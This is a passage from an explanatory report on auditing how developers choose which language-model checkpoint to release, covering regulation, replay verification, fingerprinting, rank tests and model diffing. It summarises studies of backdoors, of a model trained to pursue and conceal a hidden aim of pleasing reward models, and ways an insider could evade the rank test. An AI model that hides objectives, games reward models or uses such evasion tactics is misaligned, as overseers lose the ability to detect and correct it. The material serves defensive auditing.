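The reach figures probably overstate how much the choice of checkpoint can change a language model's general behaviour. The wildfire estimate used a pool of 3,200 variants of several types of model, while a laboratory might have a few dozen candidates, all from one pretraining run. Reversing the decision on a borderline loan is also easier than shifting a model's average behaviour. The earlier estimate of about 4 points for the best of 20 candidates is a better guide to how far the choice could bias a model towards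 a supplier, though it relies on a spread measured for jailbreaks in small models.

The benefit of extra checks may not carry over either. In the tables, every added metric depended on the same predictions the manipulator wanted to change, so each one restricted the choice. A coding benchmark gives almost no information about which accounting software a model recommends. Adding ten more capability tests will leave fewer tied candidates, but it won't limit how biased they can be unless one of the tests measures that bias.

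### What the rules require

Chou and colleagues also looked at 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, in areas from insurance to bail. They used a language model to help find the documents, then read them closely. In every area, they found requirements for some documentation. The table shows a selection.

| Rule | Use | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
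| Illinois HB 3773 | Hiring | Documentation |
| California civil rights rules on automated decisions | Hiring | Documentation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring | Documentation, and sometimes a chance to query the model |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Automated decisions generally | Documentation, and sometimes a chance to query the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Hiring, credit, insurance and others | Documentation, and sometimes the model and its training data |
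| Idaho §19-1910 | Bail and sentencing tools | The model and its training data |

None of the six jurisdictions requires developers to register a plan in advance, although some researchers do so voluntarily. Idaho's rule gives the most access, but even that wouldn't reveal that a developer had picked its model from several candidates. The EU has postponed its duties, which aren't yet in force, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

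These rules cover particular uses of a model. The AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models are more relevant to the release decision. Annex XI requires developers to document the key design choices in training and the reasons for them, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation. A regulator could argue that choosing the release checkpoint is a key design choice. But the annex doesn't mention rejected versions, so a developer could probably comply with a paragraph saying that the team picked the best overall candidate.

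California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. It focuses on catastrophic risks, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that slightly favours one supplier falls far below these thresholds. A model with a hidden loyalty might meet them, but the report describes the released model, and the law doesn't require the developer to list the other candidates it could have released.

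## Checking a choice after the release

Months after a release, users may complain that the model keeps recommending one supplier. An auditor who investigates should first check the files to confirm that the released model is one of the listed candidates and that the other candidates still exist. Otherwise, they have nothing to compare it with.

### Confirming which model the company released

The auditor recomputes each saved candidate's checksum and compares it with the one in the selection record, then does the same for the deployed file. Companies often deploy a compressed copy, which has a different checksum. In that case, the auditor can compress the saved candidate again with the same software and compare the result with the deployed file. The auditor can also rebuild an averaged model and compare it in the same way if the checkpoints that went into it are still available.

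The auditor should use the copy of the record that the team left with an outsider. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which describes a system for removing training data from a language model, acknowledges that recorded hashes give no protection against a malicious operator who controls both the file and its hash.

If some candidates are missing, training again from the original seed won't recreate them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues also separately tested the two things their seed fixed, the starting weights and the data order. Pairs of runs that shared only one of these had jailbreak profiles that correlated at 0.822, whichever one they shared. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

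The auditor also needs to know that the declared run produced the released file, since a planted variant can have an accurate checksum. The strongest check is to repeat part of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides a run into short segments and publishes a hash that commits the trainer to every checkpoint. A random value that appears only afterwards determines which segments a verifier checks. For each one, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the next saved weights.

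Suppose a 2,300-step run has 230 segments of ten steps, and the verifier repeats 20 of them, using about 9% of the run's compute. The verifier has an 89% chance of checking at least one doctored segment if there are 23 of them, but only a 9% chance if there is one. Missing a single segment matters because, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

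Even honest replays rarely match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, attributes the small differences to hardware and to the order in which chips add numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order affects the last digits. In most programming languages' default arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, so a very small deliberate change might go undetected.

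Donaghy and colleagues removed the ambiguity by making the order of additions, the random numbers and the sequence of training data the same on every type of hardware, with some loss of speed. Anyone can repeat a single step of their 1.6-billion-weight model on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches bit for bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many auditors to check different steps.

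Their method covers pretraining, but most tied candidates will differ only in post-training. Reinforcement learning like the Olmo team's would be harder to replay, because the auditor would also need every answer the model generated and the order in which the updates used them. A release team also shouldn't delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn for checking, as SciCheck does, since some of them may be candidates.

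### What fingerprints can show

If the developer didn't save enough to repeat the training, the auditor can still test whether the released model descends from the declared pretraining run. Some of these tests need only the model's outputs. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) put 971 multiple-choice questions to each of 34 models, then made 13 small edits to every question and recorded how the probabilities of the four options changed. They called this change the model's response. If an edit raises the probability of option B from 40% to 50%, for example, the response is ln(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.22. They then compared two models on the 25 questions that produced the strongest responses in both.

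The method ranked the documented parent first among 19 possible parents in all 22 cases. Average similarity was 0.97 for a model and its parent, 0.79 for other members of the same family and 0.53 for unrelated models. A parent always scored higher than an unrelated model, and higher than a relative that wasn't the parent about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues caution that the similarity score alone doesn't prove descent.

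Other fingerprints also work best between families. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal patterns associated with refusals to correctly match all 76 modified models it tested to their 6 base families. This method can help an auditor who suspects that someone revived an abandoned pretrained model, but it can't distinguish two candidates with the same parent.

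An auditor who has the weights can also test directly whether two models share ancestry. Reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change what a model does, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) build a test on this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They shuffle one model's units many times and measure how similar the original and each shuffled copy are to the other model. If the two models started from different random weights, the original is equally likely to take any place in the similarity ranking, so with 99 shuffled copies it ranks first by chance one time in 100. Among 21 public models, the test identified all 69 related pairs.

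In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) score whether two models are related by comparing the products of certain weight matrices, after removing a pattern that all trained models of this type share. The score recognised fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants on two test collections. Distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers but start from fresh weights, scored low. The score shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first.

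Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that even the random starting weights leave a faint pattern of preferences that survives training. Their test could distinguish models that started from different seeds but saw the same data in the same order. It still linked one model to its parent after another 500 billion tokens of training.

These ancestry tests wouldn't help much in telling post-training siblings apart, because siblings start from the same pretrained weights. The tests would correctly show that all twenty candidates are related to the base model. Jailbreak profiles can identify a pretraining run from as few as 50 prompts, but siblings' profiles are nearly identical.

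The two kinds of test do complement each other in one case. A second pretraining run from the original starting weights, but with slanted data, might pass an ancestry test that checks only for shared starting weights. Its jailbreak profile would probably reveal the difference, because even reruns with the original data and seed had noticeably different profiles.

To identify exactly which saved candidate was released, an auditor should compare the model files. Someone who can only query the released model would have to find prompts on which the candidates differ. Suppose one candidate refuses a request 50% of the time and another refuses it 55% of the time. Determining which one was released, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 1,100 answers to that request. With ten equally informative requests, it would take about 110 answers to each.

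### The rank test

Once the auditor has the released model and its siblings, they can check whether the choice looks like a preference for some trait. They measure the trait on all K tied candidates and rank them. If the chooser was indifferent to the trait and the candidates are interchangeable, the released model is equally likely to hold any rank, so

chance of ranking r-th or higher = r / K

Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test relies on the same reasoning, but it uses shuffled copies instead of real sibling candidates. If a developer chooses among 20 candidates without regard to a trait, the released one will have the most of that trait 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't assume that the trait is normally distributed. Noisy measurements make real steering harder to detect, but they don't increase the false-alarm rate as long as the auditor tests every candidate in the same way.

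A 5% result is weaker evidence when auditors test more than one trait, as they usually will. If they test 14 independent traits, an honest choice has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of topping the pool on at least one. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they would need to set the threshold for each trait at about 0.36%, which is impossible to reach with fewer than 280 candidates.

An audit that begins with a complaint has this problem in a less obvious form. Users noticed the supplier because the released model favours it, and they would have noticed a different bias if the model had one. If users could have complained about any of 100 independent traits, a model from a pool of 20 will rank first in the pool on about five of them by chance. The auditor can test the complaint, but a fair test needs evidence that didn't prompt it, such as the same chooser's earlier releases.

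The prior likelihood of steering matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that in one release in 1,000 an insider steers the choice towards this trait and always picks the candidate that ranks highest on it. Among 1,000 releases from pools of 20, about 50 honest choices and the one steered choice will rank highest in their pools. A model that ranks highest in its pool therefore has about a 2% chance of being the steered choice.

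A pattern over several releases is much stronger. The table assumes five releases, each from a pool of five tied candidates.

| Releases that topped their pool on the same trait | Chance if the chooser was indifferent |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 5.8% |
| At least 4 | 0.67% |
| All 5 | 0.032%, or 1 in 3,125 |

If one chooser in 1,000 steers every release, a chooser whose picks rank highest for a trait in all five pools has about a 76% chance of being one who steers. Testing 14 traits raises the chance that an innocent chooser would show this pattern on at least one of them to at most 14 in 3,125, which is still only about 0.45%. The auditor has to count every release in the period, because picking the five most suspicious out of twelve would make the pattern look rarer than it is.

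Ranking within each pool also helps distinguish steering from legitimate changes in the training data, which can shift a trait from one release to the next. If the new data affected all the siblings in a pool equally, their ranking would stay the same.

### When an honest choice tops the ranking

Candidates aren't always interchangeable. Suppose the pool contains five neighbouring checkpoints from each of four runs, the trait grows steadily during training, and the team always keeps the last checkpoint. The released model will have more of the trait than its four neighbours, even if the team didn't select for it. It will have the most of the trait in the whole pool about a quarter of the time, rather than the 5% expected if all 20 checkpoints were interchangeable. The auditor should compare it only with the last checkpoints of the other three runs, which gives a pool of four.

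Thakur and Khoury compare a suspect model's score with the scores of n unrelated models, which can give a p-value as low as 1/(n + 1). They point out that models descended from the same root count as only one, so n is effectively the number of roots.

The test also fails when the trait is correlated with legitimate quality. Users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a team that followed its user tests would have released that version without wanting flattery. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality score and an honest team releases the best scorer of 20 candidates, the released model will have, on average, half the excess that an insider could get by selecting directly for the trait. With the 2-point spread used earlier, the honest team's excess is about 1.9 points.

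The auditor can allow for this by asking whether the released model has more of the trait than its quality predicts. In this invented example, the team released candidate E.

| Candidate | Quality score | Flattering answers | Flattery predicted from quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 20% | 20.2% | −0.2 |
| B | 80.5 | 22% | 21.4% | +0.6 |
| C | 81.0 | 22% | 22.6% | −0.6 |
| D | 81.5 | 24% | 23.8% | +0.2 |
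| E | 82.0 | 25% | 25.0% | 0.0 |

The prediction is the straight line that best fits the five candidates, which rises by 2.4 points of flattery for each point of quality. E is the most flattering candidate, but it ranks third of five once the auditor adjusts for quality. Five candidates are too few to estimate the line well, so the auditor should also use siblings that failed a gate or fell outside the margin.

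This correction can hide steering if the auditor accepts any definition of quality that the chooser offers afterwards. An insider who wanted a flattering model could say they chose it for "user satisfaction". The auditor should adjust only for criteria that the team wrote into its plan before seeing the scores.

An insider who knows about the rank test can also choose a candidate below the top rank. In a pool of 20, the third-highest candidate is on average about 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.87 for the highest. Choosing it keeps roughly 60% of the gain, and the rank test gives an unremarkable 15% (3 out of 20). Repeating this would still leave a pattern, but the auditor would need more releases to see it.

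### Comparing the released model with its siblings

The auditor needs to know which trait to measure before they can rank the candidates, and the complaint may be the only clue. Researchers call searching directly for differences between related models "model diffing". With siblings, the auditor can start as a release team would, by reading the answers on which the candidates disagree most.

After a release, the auditor has better prompts than the release team did, because customers have supplied them. A million requests would include about 100 on a subject as rare as hospital equipment was in the earlier example. The auditor can run those requests through the rejected checkpoints, where privacy rules for customer data allow it.

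They can also look at probabilities instead of answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, they calculate

difference = ln P(y | x, released model) − ln P(y | x, sibling)

and sort the results by size. If the released model gives a supplier's name a 29% chance of coming next and a sibling gives it 24%, the difference is about 0.19. The model computes these probabilities every time it answers, so the auditor can read them off once they have fixed the start of the answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap by counting recommendations, they would need about 1,200 answers from each model.

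Most of the differences will be unimportant, such as one sibling using more bullet points. Comparing the released model with only one sibling doesn't reveal which of the two is unusual. The auditor should compare the released model with the average of all its siblings and check whether the gap is large relative to the differences among the siblings.

Another option is to compare the models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of components, called features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of content. Siblings from one pretraining run share most of their internal organisation. This makes them hard to fingerprint, but it should help here, because a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model may work on all of them.

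Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, provide some support for this. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have a hidden objective, then examined it with an autoencoder trained on the original Llama model. One feature was active when the model acted on the objective, even across behaviours that looked unrelated, such as recommending films and adding needless decimal places.

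In the original model, though, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so its meaning was far from obvious. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what to look for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped anyone who didn't. They also deliberately trained the objective into the model, and a preference that arose by chance between two seeds would probably leave a fainter trace.

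### What the auditing game found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden trait, a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team gave a model a concealed objective, and four others tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score an AI system's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. The first team trained the model on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these mistakes. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The team also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

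Three of the auditing teams had the model and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. The successful teams found the objective through the small set of documents about reward models' mistakes. Some used sparse autoencoders to find features that were very active on those documents, and others used carefully designed prompts to get the model to reveal information. The fastest team used an autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of the training data would also have worked.

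Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and experience, so the game can't show which technique is best. Marks and colleagues also warn that the documents stated the idea explicitly, which may have made the search unrealistically easy. They expect some techniques to work less well when a behaviour comes from influences spread thinly across the training data.

A trait that an insider picked from natural variation is an extreme case of this. Nobody wrote documents about the supplier or rewarded the model for recommending it. If the candidates differ only in their post-training seeds, they all learned from the same examples, and the preference came from the order of those examples. The auditor could read every example without learning why this model favors the supplier more than the other candidates do, so the method that worked for three teams would fail.

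In other ways the auditor's task is easier than that of the teams in the game, who had no rejected checkpoints to compare with and faced a model trained to hide its objective. In the Llama version, automated questioning often got the model to admit its objective before this training. Afterwards the model almost never admitted it, even when the questioner already knew what it was. A model that favors a supplier by accident has had no such training, so its preference should show up in ordinary tests once someone asks about suppliers.

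### What an auditor can conclude about intent

An insider has to find a trait before choosing a candidate for it, so to judge intent, it is most useful to check whether anyone tested the candidates for the trait before the choice. The auditor should search the computing cluster's records for evaluations that the team didn't list, and the storage logs for people who copied several candidates. If one engineer ran a set of supplier questions on all twenty candidates and never mentioned it, that is much stronger evidence of intent than the released model's rank.

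Even that isn't conclusive, because the engineer may have run a sensible trait test and forgotten to log it. The auditor should ask what the engineer did next. An engineer who saw the results and then argued for the candidate with the strongest lean, on other grounds, is more suspect than one who argued against it or took no part in the decision. Finding no such tests is weaker evidence of innocence, since tests run on a private copy of the weights leave few records.

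The other findings support conclusions of different strength:

- If the released file matches no listed candidate, either the list is incomplete or someone swapped the weights. The auditor can say so without discussing anyone's motives.
- If the model has far more of the trait than any sibling, planting becomes more likely than picking, and the auditor should replay the training and inspect the data.
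- If the model tops its pool once, the result is consistent with chance, and the report should say that in plain words.
- If one person's choices repeatedly top their pools on the same trait, after allowing for quality, the auditor has good reason to investigate that person. The pattern still doesn't show what they knew, because a legitimate taste for a certain writing style might also favour the trait.

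People who choose a checkpoint honestly often can't prove it, because they can't show that they didn't run a private test. "The scores were level and I preferred this one" may be the complete truth, and demanding proof would penalise ordinary judgement. If a company audits forty honest choices from pools of twenty, testing one trait for each, about two of the chosen checkpoints will rank highest in their pools by chance. If it dismissed people on that basis, it would dismiss about two innocent people and might catch nobody.

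It makes more sense to deal with the model separately from the person who chose it. The company can replace the released model with a less biased checkpoint from the same near-tie. This should barely change the scores, since the team had already judged the two to be equally good. The company can make the switch the day the auditor confirms the bias, without waiting for a finding about motive. It can also tell customers what it found.

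The company can discipline people for breaches it can establish without guessing at motives, such as deleting candidates before the agreed date or leaving a known candidate off the list. If the record is poor because nobody required a good one, the company should bear the consequences, not the engineer who made the choice. The engineer should also see the evidence and be able to suggest other explanations, because they may know why the candidates weren't interchangeable.

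If doubts remain, the company can have someone else propose the next few releases or settle ties with a public random draw. Neither step implies guilt, and a draw also protects the chooser from further suspicion.
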